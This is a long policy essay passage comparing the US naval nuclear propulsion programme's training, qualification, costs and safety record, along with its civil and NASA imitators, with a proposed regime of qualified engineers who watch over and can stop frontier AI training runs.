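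Funding also contributes to the safety record. In *Testimony*, Houston (2024) requested $2.12 billion for fiscal 2025 for the Energy Department side of the programme alone. Some of this money pays for scientists to examine used reactor cores and compare their condition with the designers' predictions, so they can correct their methods before an error causes trouble at sea.

The organisation that designs a reactor also hears about its faults for decades, which gives it a reason to avoid leaving problems for others. Single ownership also preserves knowledge. Houston describes how the programme recently refuelled two Los Angeles-class submarines, although nobody had refuelled that class for nearly 15 years and the new cores had been in storage for decades. In AI, the people who trained a model may have left the company by the time a fault appears.

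Secrecy could make the record look better than it is. The Navy would struggle to hide a melted core, because sailors would fall ill, a ship would disappear from service and foreign ports would test their water. It could more easily hide or miss smaller failures. In 2008 it disclosed that the submarine USS Houston had been leaking slightly radioactive water for about two years, including in Japanese ports. The total radioactivity was tiny, but the crew had not noticed the leak. Secrecy probably conceals near misses, the data a researcher would most need to measure the effect of training.

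Senior instructors at Charleston cheated on a qualification exam for at least seven years, and no reactor accident followed. That would be surprising if safety depended heavily on the exam, so it weakens the case for examinations. But the sailors had also passed oral boards and stood supervised watches, and a system with several layers of protection can lose one for years before anything happens. Rickover's claim still holds in a weaker form, in which the parts support one another but the system can tolerate the failure of one for a while.

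People matter most where the design leaves room for a fatal mistake. At SL-1 and Chazhma Bay the reactor was shut down and workers were handling control rods, so no automatic shutdown could have saved them. AI development looks more like maintenance on a badly protected reactor than a routine watch on a well-protected one. An engineer can give an agent access to live systems in a few minutes, and no physical property of the model limits the damage. Qualified people are therefore more valuable for AI than the naval record alone would suggest, and their mistakes are more dangerous.

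### High-reliability research and its critics

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, began studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. They spent time aboard aircraft carriers, mainly watching flight operations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes young crews who landed aircraft safely on a crowded deck despite constant turnover. The crews trained all the time, and several people checked each important step. In routine periods they followed rank, but when the pace rose, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

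That is some distance from Rickover's insistence on one responsible person and exact compliance with procedures.

*Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (Bierly and Spender, 1995) examines nuclear submarines and argues that formal rules and central control worked because the crews shared a culture, built up through selection, training and long experience, that guided how they applied the rules. If so, a company that copied the examinations without the culture would get much less benefit. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a single successful organisation. To show that culture made the difference, a researcher would also need to find fleets with the same rules that lacked the culture and did worse.

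The sociologist Charles Perrow made the opposing case in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in some systems, small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee and spread too fast for anyone to intervene, so serious accidents will eventually happen however good the staff are. He added that safety rules can make the problem worse by complicating the system. Naval reactors do not clearly refute him, because his theory would predict fewer accidents in such simple, stable plants than in large civil ones.

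Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both views on the American nuclear weapons force in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). That force also had strict discipline and careful selection, and it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm. Because of a wiring fault, this set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway.

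Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide or play down such events, so the organisation learned less from them than it should have. If naval reactor crews did the same, the accident record would look the same as it does now until the first accident.

La Porte replied in 1994 that the Berkeley group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident. The group had described how some organisations performed better than expected, and he thought the two approaches could complement each other. The reply is fair, but it means high-reliability research can claim only to list habits that safe organisations share, not to show which of those habits make them safe.

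Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues criticised both schools in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They argued that both confuse reliability, which means that parts do what their designers specified, with safety, which means that the system avoids harm. Every part can meet its specification and the system can still fail, as Thresher's reactor shutdown illustrates. They also pointed out that a carrier can slow down or suspend flying when conditions are too dangerous, so its success is weak evidence about systems that cannot. Leveson has praised SUBSAFE for concentrating on a few well-defined hazards and demanding evidence that the ship controls them.

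A defender of the Berkeley research could answer that somebody still has to notice when the specification is wrong, and that well-trained people who feel free to speak up are more likely to do so. Researchers could use near misses to help test this, by checking how often a qualified person caught a problem that the automatic protections had missed, and whether less qualified people caught fewer. The Navy does not release most of the reports they would need. AI companies record almost everything their agents and engineers do, and could let outside researchers make that comparison within a year or two.

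## What the regime costs

Naval Reactors' budget doesn't show what the Navy pays to qualify its operators. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $2.134 billion for fiscal 2026 and a request of $2.394 billion for 2027. Almost a third of the request is for construction, mainly of a plant for handling spent fuel, and most of the rest is for reactor technology, laboratories and clean-up. The Navy's own budget covers sailors' pay and the ships.

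Two budget lines are more relevant to a regime for AI engineers. Headquarters and field staff cost $61.5 million in 2026, less than 3% of the total. Running the one working prototype in New York cost about $97 million, although the laboratories also use it to test equipment. An AI regulator would therefore need far less than $2 billion a year to oversee engineers, unless it also took over designing the models.

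### Time and money per operator

According to a base briefing hosted by the South Carolina Department of Commerce, training takes 12 months for officers and up to 20 for enlisted sailors. Students spend six of those months at the Charleston training unit, where they work about 1,500 hours, or 58 hours a week, including rotating shifts. The unit has 1,400 Navy and 400 civilian staff and trains about 3,000 operators a year. Because each stays six months, about 1,500 are there at any time, so staff outnumber students.

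The Navy spends several hundred thousand dollars training each person before they reach a ship, according to *The U.S. Navy Has a Nuclear Workforce Problem* by Barrientos, who ran the reactor department of the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. If training costs $300,000 and the sailor leaves after a typical first sea assignment of 4.5 years, the Navy has paid about $67,000 in training for each year at sea.

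To reduce this cost, the Navy plans to spend $338 million on full-scale simulators at Charleston. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, describe the programme's existing simulators as equal in fidelity to working plants and cheaper to train on. Rickover would have disputed that they are equal in fidelity, and the report does not compare how simulator-trained and plant-trained operators perform later. Construction of the new simulators was due to start in 2026, but the first class will not use them until the mid-2030s. An AI company could not wait ten years for training equipment, because the systems it imitated would have been replaced by then.

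### People who fail or leave

*Gender Differences in Post-Bootcamp, Pre-Fleet Losses* (Geraghty, Parcell and colleagues, 2018) followed recruits whom the Navy had promised nuclear jobs. Of those who enlisted between 2010 and 2014, 65% of men and 56% of women reached the fleet as nuclear operators. Another 18% of the men and 15% of the women went to sea in a different job, so the Navy kept some of its investment in them. These figures are old, but they are the best public ones.

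Women left training more often than men with similar test scores. Women were more often discharged under codes for health or family reasons, and men under codes for misconduct. A demanding course can evidently lose people for reasons that have little to do with their ability to run a reactor.

Many operators also leave early. At the rates of 2008 to 2012, only 27% of men and 16% of women in surface nuclear jobs would still be serving after about seven years. The nuclear field had the third-lowest rate for men and the lowest for women among the nine jobs that Geraghty and colleagues list. The rates for clerks were 36% for men and 25% for women, and those for machinist's mates on conventional ships were 17% and 16%. Nuclear sailors are also among the most expensive to recruit and train.

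The Navy pays heavily to recruit and keep nuclear operators. Its *Change to Nuclear Officer Bonus and Incentive Pay Rates* (2025) raised the officers' continuation bonus to $50,000 a year, and to $60,000 for some senior commanders who commit to at least two more years. New recruits could get up to $75,000 for enlisting in fiscal 2026, according to the unofficial site Navy CyberSpace. Barrientos describes an electronics technician in San Diego with three years' service, who earns about $72,000 a year and could get up to $30,000 more by re-enlisting for four years. Equivalent civilian nuclear jobs start at $120,000 to $150,000.

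Pay may not be the main reason officers leave. *Nuclear Officer Bonus & Incentive Pay (NOBIP) and Retention*, a study funded by the Naval Postgraduate School, found that, among the 2,058 officers it analysed, those who were married, had dependants or faced high civilian unemployment were more likely to stay. It recommended that the Navy study the non-financial reasons for leaving before raising the bonus again. Barrientos blames long deployments and burnout as well as pay. He also suggests helping officers obtain a professional engineering licence, which might persuade some to stay but would also make it easier for others to leave.

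### Strain on the crews

The programme's laboratories and training sites reported 0.73 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 working hours in 2025, compared with 2.6 in American industry generally. The rate is weak evidence about life on a nuclear ship, because it excludes crews and many of the people it covers are engineers and scientists.

Disrupted sleep is one of the few burdens that researchers have measured in a reactor department. In *Operational Assessment of the 5-h On/10-h Off Watchstanding Schedule on a US Navy Ship* (2016), Shattuck and Matsangas tracked operators on the carrier Nimitz. The operators averaged about seven hours' sleep a day, but the 15-hour cycle kept moving their sleep to different times, and about once every three days it kept them awake for some 22 hours. Their mood worsened during the study. An AI company can avoid this schedule, since its staff go home after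 a shift.

Evidence on mental health is much more limited and comes mostly from investigations that followed a death. Jacob Slocum, a sailor on the carrier Theodore Roosevelt, died by suicide in 2022. He had passed the nuclear schools but fallen behind on his qualifications aboard ship. Walsh (2023) reports that the ship sent him to a disciplinary hearing, where he said he no longer wanted to be in the Navy. His superiors restricted him to the ship and told him to keep trying to qualify. Visits to the ship's mental health staff had jumped that June and July, and almost half the cases came from the reactor department.

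The Navy's investigation also found that 24 sailors had left the ship for mental health reasons since June 2022 and another 14 had moved to shore duty, according to WHRO (2023). The reactor department accounted for six of the first group and eight of the second, or 14 of the 38. Barrientos's department on a sister ship had about 530 people, and a carrier of this class has a crew of roughly 3,000 without its air wing. If the Roosevelt was similar, the rate of these departures was about 2.7 times as high among reactor staff as among the rest of the crew.

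One ship in one bad year can't establish a rate for the fleet, and the Roosevelt was also in a shipyard, which is hard on any crew. After several suicides on the carrier George Washington, Navy investigators noted that a carrier's sailors were more than twice as likely to die by suicide when the ship was in a shipyard as when it was at sea, or three times as likely after allowing for the smaller crew (U.S. Medicine's *Navy Investigates Sailor Suicides Exacerbated by Shipyard Maintenance Periods*). Those figures cover whole crews. The Pentagon's annual suicide reports do not give a separate rate for nuclear-trained sailors, so nobody outside the Navy can say whether their rate is higher than that of other sailors of the same age.

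Slocum's case still suggests that a qualification system can put too much pressure on people who are struggling. A former shipmate told WHRO that the Navy is reluctant to release people who have passed its nuclear schools, and blames the ship if they then fail to qualify. An organisation that is short of operators and has spent $300,000 on a struggling trainee has a strong motive to keep pushing them. AI engineers can resign, so the same pressure would probably lead to turnover. A company could reduce the pressure by letting people give up a qualification without losing pay or facing discipline.

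### Obedience and initiative

Critics of the nuclear Navy complain that it rewards compliance more than initiative. *Turn the Ship Around!* (2012), a memoir by the former submarine captain David Marquet, gives an example. During a drill on the Santa Fe with the reactor shut down, Marquet ordered a speed that the backup motor did not have. The officer on watch knew this but repeated the order anyway, and later said he did so because the captain told him to. Marquet then had officers announce what they intended to do and why, instead of waiting for orders. He reports that the ship's inspection results and retention improved greatly.

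Marquet's story is one captain's account of his own success. But the officer in it had the right knowledge and had passed every examination, and neither helped because he didn't speak up. The Navy does teach its operators to question what they see and to correct each other forcefully. Marquet also changed how his crew worked without leaving the naval regime, so strict procedures and initiative can coexist, though whether they do seems to depend a good deal on the captain.

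A single powerful director can also cut technical debate short. In the late 1960s Rickover pressed for a fast submarine with a larger reactor while other Navy designers worked on an alternative called CONFORM. *Cold War Submarines* (Polmar and Moore, 2004) describes how his design won and became the Los Angeles class. The Navy never built the alternative, so it is impossible to know whether it lost anything by choosing Rickover's design.

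This drawback could be more serious in AI than it was for reactors. The Navy had settled on one type of reactor by the 1960s and could discourage departures from it without much harm. AI researchers are still looking for ways to control their strongest models, and some useful ideas will come from junior people who think the standard procedure is wrong. If an examining board fails candidates for disagreeing with current practice, the company will select against those people. A candidate should be able to pass by explaining the procedure accurately and then arguing that it is mistaken.

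### What licensing has bought in other occupations

Economists have studied state licensing for decades, mostly by comparing places that adopted a rule with places that did not. The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from studying midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, many American states and cities began requiring midwives to be licensed, at different times and with different conditions. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees used the differences in timing to estimate that licensing reduced deaths of mothers by about 6 to 7%. They found weaker evidence that it reduced infant deaths.

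At the time, roughly 650 American mothers died for every 100,000 births, so the estimate implies about 40 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. If the drop came from better midwifery, it is more impressive because midwives attended only a minority of births by the end of the period. But it could also have come from women switching to doctors as unlicensed midwives stopped work, and the death rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

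Later rules did less for patients. Some states require trained nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision or agreement, and others let them practise independently. *Competitive Effects of Scope of Practice Restrictions* (Markowitz and colleagues, 2017) compared births under both kinds of law. The restrictions made no clear difference to infants' health, while states without them had fewer caesarean sections and induced labours. These midwives had already qualified, so there were fewer gaps in their knowledge for the extra requirement to correct.

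Bad wiring can kill people who had no dealings with the electrician. Carroll and Gaston (1981) found more accidental electrocutions in states with stricter licensing, perhaps because electricians were scarcer and more people did the work themselves. The study compared states at one point in time, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. *Life, Limbs, and Licensing* (Kleiner and Park, 2014) used data from 1992 to 2007 and found that stricter rules were associated with higher pay for electricians but not with fewer injuries or deaths among them, though it did not measure harm to householders.

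Airline pilots are closer to naval operators, because a single error can kill hundreds of people. In February 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50. Congress responded by requiring co-pilots to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 flying hours. Co-pilots could previously start with about 250. Yet both pilots in the crash had well over 1,500 hours, and investigators blamed the captain's wrong response to a stall warning.

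No good causal study shows whether the rule, in force since 2013, has prevented accidents. No American passenger airline had another crash that killed more than one person until January 2025, but more than four years of that period came before the rule. The Pilot Source Study of 2015 compared recruits at regional airlines before and after the change. Later recruits had more hours but tended to need more extra training and to complete it less often. Airlines were also hiring from a shrinking pool at the time, and several of the researchers worked at universities that train pilots, so the result is suggestive at best. It fits the worry that pilots can build up hours by towing banners in good weather, which prepares them poorly for a stall at night in an airliner.

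The effects on wages and entry are better established. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, compared neighbouring areas across state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27%. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) estimated that licensing raised wages by about 15% and cut employment by about 29% in occupations that some states license and others do not. They put the net loss at 12% of the total value that workers and consumers get from the occupation. The main reason to license AI engineers is to protect third parties from harm, and an estimate like this would miss most of that benefit because it values quality by what customers are willing to pay.

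Licensing probably worked for early midwives because many had no formal training, and simple precautions such as clean hands were known to save lives. Engineers at the leading AI companies already have plenty of general skill, so an examination in machine learning would exclude few dangerous people. A comparable gain would come from teaching specific precautions that some engineers don't know, such as not using a model's reasoning to calculate its reward. Requiring years of experience would be the worst choice, because the few companies that train frontier models would control who could get that experience.

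### A recruitment sum for an AI company

Suppose a company keeps ten posts staffed around the clock. At 5.6 people per post, it needs 56 qualified engineers. If a fifth of them leave each year, it must replace 11.2 engineers annually. If a quarter of trainees fail, it must start about 15 trainees a year (11.2 ÷ 0.75) to do so. Filling all the posts for the first time would take about 75 trainees (56 ÷ 0.75).

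The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Trainees who must start each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 36% do not qualify, as in the naval intake of 2010 to 2014 | 18 |
| A third of qualified engineers leave each year | 25 |
| The company doubles its posts within the year | 90 |

Growth matters far more than failure. The Navy trains people for a fleet whose size barely changes, but a successful AI company might double its posts in a year and would then be tempted to lower the pass mark to fill them.

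The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI had about 4,000 employees and that its stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A watch of 56 people would have been 1.4% of that workforce, but a much larger share of the people who understand the training systems well enough to take charge of a run. If the company had 400 such people, the watch would take one in seven of them away from other work, and losing that work would probably hurt the company more than paying them would.

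At $1.5 million each, the 56 engineers would cost $84 million a year. Fifteen trainees for six months would add $11 million. The Navy's ratio of staff to students would require nine or ten instructors, who would add about $14 million. The total is about $109 million, which is 1.1% of what a company with a $10 billion annual computing budget spends on computing. Some of this isn't new spending, because companies already pay people to monitor their runs.

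The company might have to pay more to get volunteers, because night shifts spent reading logs will not appeal to many researchers who joined to build new models. The Navy's re-enlistment bonus adds up to 42% to the pay of the technician in Barrientos's example. The same percentage of $1.5 million is about $625,000 a year, which would raise the cost of the watch itself from $84 million to about $119 million. The company could recruit some of its watch from other fields, such as network operations or the nuclear Navy, and train them for the job. But Houston, the head of Naval Reactors, told senators in April 2026 that his programme already finds it increasingly hard to attract skilled civilian staff, and competition from the company could make that harder.

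### Delay and the advantage of size

Time is a bigger problem than money for a leading company. If a training project involves 20 reserved actions a year that must happen in sequence, and each waits two days for a qualified approver, the project loses 40 days. If an approver is always on shift and takes two hours per action, it loses 40 hours. A company in a race therefore has a reason to staff the watch generously, since a thin watch saves some salaries but delays the project by more than a month.

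Unnecessary stops cost less than one might expect. A cluster of 100,000 chips that costs $2 per chip an hour wastes $200,000 every hour it sits idle. A six-hour false alarm every month would cost $14.4 million a year and delay progress by three days. That is a real loss, but a company could accept it in exchange for engineers who are willing to stop a run.

A rival that skipped these requirements would still gain some time. If the law covered every American developer, all would face a similar delay and none would fall far behind the others, but a foreign competitor might gain on them. How much this matters depends on the size of the lead and on what the delay prevents. A few days a year would rarely decide a race, but six months without new training runs could, and that might happen if the law took effect before anyone had qualified. A government could avoid such a gap by letting experienced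 staff take the examination early and by phasing in the reserved actions over a year or two. Accidents also cause delays, as when OpenAI and Anthropic paused evaluations in the summer of 2026.

The staffing requirement would burden small companies most. A developer with 100 employees and two continuous posts would need about 11 qualified people, more than a tenth of its staff, while a company with 4,000 employees could fill ten posts with 1.4% of its staff. Large companies might support a strict rule because it would make it harder for small ones to compete, much as established electricians benefit when fewer people can enter their trade.

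A government would do better to tie the number of posts to what a model can do and what it has access to than to exempt small developers, because a small team may obtain the weights of a very capable model that somebody else trained. A small developer with no agents running overnight could then shut everything down at six o'clock and staff a single daytime shift with one or two people. Small developers that need continuous cover could share a watch service, provided that its engineers had qualified on each client's system and could stop a run without asking the client first. However, the service would have access to several companies' models, which would make it an attractive target for anyone trying to steal weights.

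## Earlier attempts to copy the naval regime, and how AI differs

Other organisations have already copied parts of the naval regime. The American civil nuclear industry hired operators from the US Navy and later borrowed some of its methods. NASA studied the Navy's safety programmes before and after it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and Australia is sending sailors through the Navy's schools. None of these efforts was a controlled trial, but they copied different parts of the regime and had different results.

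### Navy veterans at Three Mile Island

Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, opened in 1957 using technology that Rickover's office had developed for ships. For decades afterwards, former naval officers and enlisted operators took jobs throughout the industry. Houston writes in an article for the American Nuclear Society that they brought a culture of personal responsibility with them. The power companies hired them without adopting the selection, prototype training or live casualty drills that had formed them.

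All four men in the control room at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 were Navy veterans, as Devanney notes in *TMI Lessons*. Just after 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling loop, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, all as designed. But the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding it open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and over a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

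The operators were watching the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling loop. The tank holds water with steam above it, and the steam absorbs sudden changes in pressure. If the tank fills completely with water, which operators call "going solid", pressure becomes harder to control and can damage the pipes. The operators also used the water level in the tank to judge how much water the reactor had. That morning the water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the tank, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water.

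Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators feared that the system would go solid (fill completely with water), so within minutes they switched one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. If they had left both running, the accident would have been minor. Instead, the top of the core came out of the water, and about half the fuel melted.

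Many of the operators at Three Mile Island had learned in the Navy never to let a pressuriser fill completely with water, according to Microsoft's article on the accident. In the article, James Mahaffey, who wrote *Atomic Accidents*, explains that this rule suits the small, low-powered reactors in submarines. Size matters because fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, at first about 6% of the reactor's earlier output. At Three Mile Island, that was about 160 megawatts. By outside estimates, a submarine reactor of the time had less than a tenth of the plant's power, so its crew would have had much less heat to remove and could have prioritised the pressuriser with less risk.

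The civil industry taught the same rule, so naval habits alone probably did not cause the accident, and a recruit with no naval background might well have done the same. The American Nuclear Society's *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle* defends the operators, arguing that all the training materials and procedures reflected a mistaken idea of how the plant would respond. Other parts of the naval regime might have helped, since an operator who joins a new ship must requalify on that ship's plant and explain the reasons for its procedures.

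### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to chair the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission found that the plant's operator training met the NRC's standard, and that its candidates had scored above the national average on the licensing examinations. Yet the training had left them unprepared, partly because it gave too little attention to the principles of reactor safety. This weighs against qualifying AI engineers mainly by examination, because these operators had done well on a test that did not measure what they needed.

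The commission agreed that the operators had turned a small incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed the people who had trained and equipped them. Its overview, in U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), describes more than 100 alarms sounding in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. The written procedures were confusing enough to support the wrong action. Regulators and companies had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe, which automatic equipment would have to handle, but had neglected smaller faults, which develop slowly and which people have to control.

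There had also been a warning in 1977, when operators at Davis-Besse, the plant where workers later found a hole in the reactor lid, mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling in similar circumstances. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to send operators clear instructions. It had still not done so thirteen months later, when the accident at Three Mile Island happened. Given all these shortcomings, the commission thought such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

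It also warned against responding to the accident with only more rules. The regulations were already so complex that companies and the NRC treated compliance as if it were safety.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In June 1979 the NRC's chairman wrote to thank Rickover for his account of naval operator training (Hendrie, 1979). The power companies went further and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to set standards for themselves. They persuaded Dennis Wilkinson, the first captain of *Nautilus*, to run it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Remembering the 100th Birthday of Vice Admiral Wilkinson*. Zack Pate, who led it later, had commanded nuclear submarines and served as a special assistant to Rickover, according to the Naval Submarine League.

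INPO copied the naval examining board fairly closely. About every two years, a team that includes experienced people from other companies visits each plant, watches the crews work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO also accredits training courses and circulates reports of faults, so a warning like the one from Davis-Besse should now reach every operator who needs it.

INPO lacks most of Rickover's authority, since it does not design reactors, license operators or order plants to shut down. Its influence comes mainly from the companies' chief executives, who hear one another's grades at a closed yearly meeting, and from the industry's insurer, which charges less for well-rated plants. Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the executives' belief that an accident at one plant would harm them all. American law strengthens that interest by requiring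 every reactor owner to contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after a regulator had closed the plant. INPO had complained to the owner for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing report to the company's directors. It had no power to dismiss executives, but the pressure led the top two to leave in 1988.

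The industry's results improved greatly over the same period. The figures below cover all American power reactors and are rounded from Energy Information Administration and NRC figures. A person-rem is a unit for the combined radiation dose of everyone who worked at a plant.

| Year | Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | Average yearly dose per reactor, in person-rem |
|---|---|---|
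| 1980 | 56% | 790 |
| 1990 | 66% | 330 |
| 2000 | 88% | 120 |
| 2010 | 91% | 80 |

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell too. The median plant had about seven for every 7,000 hours of operation in 1980, and about none by 2000.

INPO was responsible for only part of the improvement in plant performance. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required better simulators, more staff and a technical adviser on each shift. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets, and plants that had earned a regulated return now earned more by running more. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked a 10% rise in operating performance to the opening of markets and the sale of plants to a few large operators. Owners also closed some weak plants and learned to run the others longer between refuellings.

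The timing gives a little evidence about what caused the improvements. Plants still produced only 58% of their maximum output in 1985, so INPO's first years did little to raise it. But radiation doses more than halved in the 1980s, before the markets opened, which suggests that the NRC, INPO or both helped reduce them. Every nuclear power company joined INPO, so we have no comparison group to separate its effect from the NRC's. INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse while acid was eating through its reactor lid and did not find the hole.

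### NASA and the technical authority

NASA began comparing itself with the Navy in August 2002. Its team studied SUBSAFE first, then held a detailed meeting with Naval Reactors on 30 January 2003. Two days later the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The team resumed work that spring, and in May its members attended a Naval Reactors training session on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger.

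According to the team's progress report, NASA (2003), Naval Reactors wrote requirements that people could meet and allowed very few exceptions. NASA often set a goal instead, expected some designs to miss it, and had the programme manager sign a waiver for each one that did. Naval Reactors also expected managers to make sure somebody examined a proposal critically even when nobody disagreed with it.

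The machines also differed. A fault in the Shuttle could quickly lead to catastrophe, whereas a naval reactor usually leaves people time to respond. The Navy had also had more practice. By 2003 it had run 27 plant designs for a total of 5,400 reactor-years, an average of 200 per design, while the Shuttle had flown 113 times.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) had several Naval Reactors veterans on its staff, including its executive secretary. In a passage that NASA quotes in its response, the board called for a technical authority, independent of the Shuttle programme, with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them". According to a Department of Energy transcript, one investigator later said that the Navy's checks and balances had worked well, particularly in SUBSAFE.

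SUBSAFE was the closer model because it separates control of technical requirements from control of cost and schedule. In Naval Reactors, one director is responsible for everything, and NASA's team thought this arrangement was more like the Shuttle programme's than SUBSAFE's was. Both naval programmes have good records, so separating engineers from managers cannot be essential to safety, though it may be a sensible protection where no single director has both the expertise and the time to judge.

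NASA applied the board's idea by giving "technical warrants" to individual experts. Each warrant holder controlled the requirements for one system, such as the orbiter, or for one branch of engineering. They did not report to programme managers, and their work had separate funding. According to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), each holder was to exercise this authority "as an individual, not an organization", a principle much like Rickover's. Some people complained privately about how long the reviews took, although the chairman of the Shuttle's mission management team welcomed the independent advice.

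Insulating foam had destroyed Columbia. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece broke off again but missed the shuttle. A month later, seven members of the group that had checked NASA's reforms warned in a note that judging the reforms one at a time might leave an impression of accomplishment that the whole did not justify (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). One of the seven, William Wegner, had been Rickover's deputy, and the warning resembles Rickover's own about adopting his system in pieces.

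NASA ended the warrants after about a year. In early 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, returned authority over requirements to the engineering departments. These reported through the directors of NASA's centres and stayed outside the programme managers' control. Before a flight, the engineers certified that the requirements were safe, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety staff checked. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three such authorities, for engineering, safety and health, and presents them as carrying out the board's recommendation.

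The Shuttle flew another 22 times without losing a crew, but that is little evidence of whether the reform worked. The Shuttle had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three, or (111 ÷ 113)²².

Later evidence is not encouraging. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule suffered thruster failures while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. The astronauts were unhurt and came home in another spacecraft. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an investigation found "overly risk-tolerant" leadership, and that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called decision making and leadership at both Boeing and NASA more troubling than the hardware. According to NASA, its safety panel also named technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges in the panel's 2025 report.

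### Australians inside the American system

Australia has avoided most of the difficulty of copying the American regime by joining it. Under AUKUS, its 2021 security partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to buy American nuclear submarines in the 2030s and later build its own with British and American help. Its sailors take the American courses alongside Americans.

*First Royal Australian Navy Enlisted Students Graduate Nuclear Power Training* (Randall, 2025) reports that the first eight Australian enlisted sailors graduated from the Charleston training unit in April 2025, along with five officers. Six other officers had graduated earlier. The new graduates then went to American submarines to continue qualifying. Australia has therefore adopted the American curriculum, examiners, working plants and practice at sea together.

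The arrangement is too new to have a safety record, and it depends on US schools having room. Nineteen graduates also add little to a unit that trains about 3,000 operators a year. Australia will find out how well the regime transfers only when it runs a submarine with its own crew, instructors and maintenance yards. An AI company could do something similar on a small scale by sending its engineers to qualify at another company, but few companies would let a rival's staff watch a training run.

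### What helped the copies

The table compares the three cases on six conditions that seem to have mattered. Three cases cannot prove which conditions are necessary.

| Condition | Civil plants after 1979 | Space Shuttle | Australian submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | The same plants ran for decades | One vehicle design, but few flights | A mature American design |
| Known ways to fail | Much better known after the accident | Foam loss was known but tolerated | The US Navy shares its experience |
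| Margin for error | Moderate, with automatic shutdown | Little during launch and re-entry | Large |
| One technical authority | No, the owners and the NRC share it | Warrant holders for a year, then engineering departments | Naval Reactors during training |
| Power to remove people | Owners and the NRC, with pressure from INPO | NASA's managers | The Navy can fail a student |
| Harm from others' accidents | Strong | Not applicable, as NASA was the only operator | Strong, as an accident could close ports to all three navies |

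The civil nuclear industry improved without a single technical authority, so having one may matter less than Rickover believed. Other pressures compensated for its absence: a regulator could shut a plant, and every owner had reason to fear an accident at the worst-run plant. NASA had only one Shuttle programme, and there was no outside operator with a stake in its safety to press it to improve.

### Frontier AI on the same conditions

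AI methods change much faster than reactor designs did. When a design served for 200 reactor-years, the Navy had time to find its weaknesses and teach them, but a frontier model may be its company's best for only a few months. Models also accumulate use faster, because agents complete so many tasks, so staff soon learn about common faults. They learn less about rare faults, which may not be present in the next model.

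Old experience can even mislead operators. The rule against going solid, which made sense on a small reactor, helped to ruin a large one. AISI's judgement about internet access failed in the same way once the models became stronger. The Navy reasonably handles this problem by requalifying people on each new ship, but an AI company would have to do so several times a year. It would help if each procedure stated the assumption behind it, such as "this model cannot find new security flaws", so that somebody knew when to withdraw it.

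Operators can follow a procedure only if somebody knows the right action. In the case of Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox understood that the pumps had to stay on. An AI company usually knows how to contain an immediate problem and can train people to do it. But it often doesn't know how to change the model so that the problem won't return, because that is still a research problem.

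AI systems have less natural margin than a reactor, but a company can add some. It can limit an agent to a short list of permitted actions, require approval for large changes, and release a new model to a few users first. These measures give people time to respond, as the design of a naval plant does. They also slow work down, so a company under pressure may remove them one at a time, each for a plausible reason. NASA's waivers show how such exceptions can become routine.

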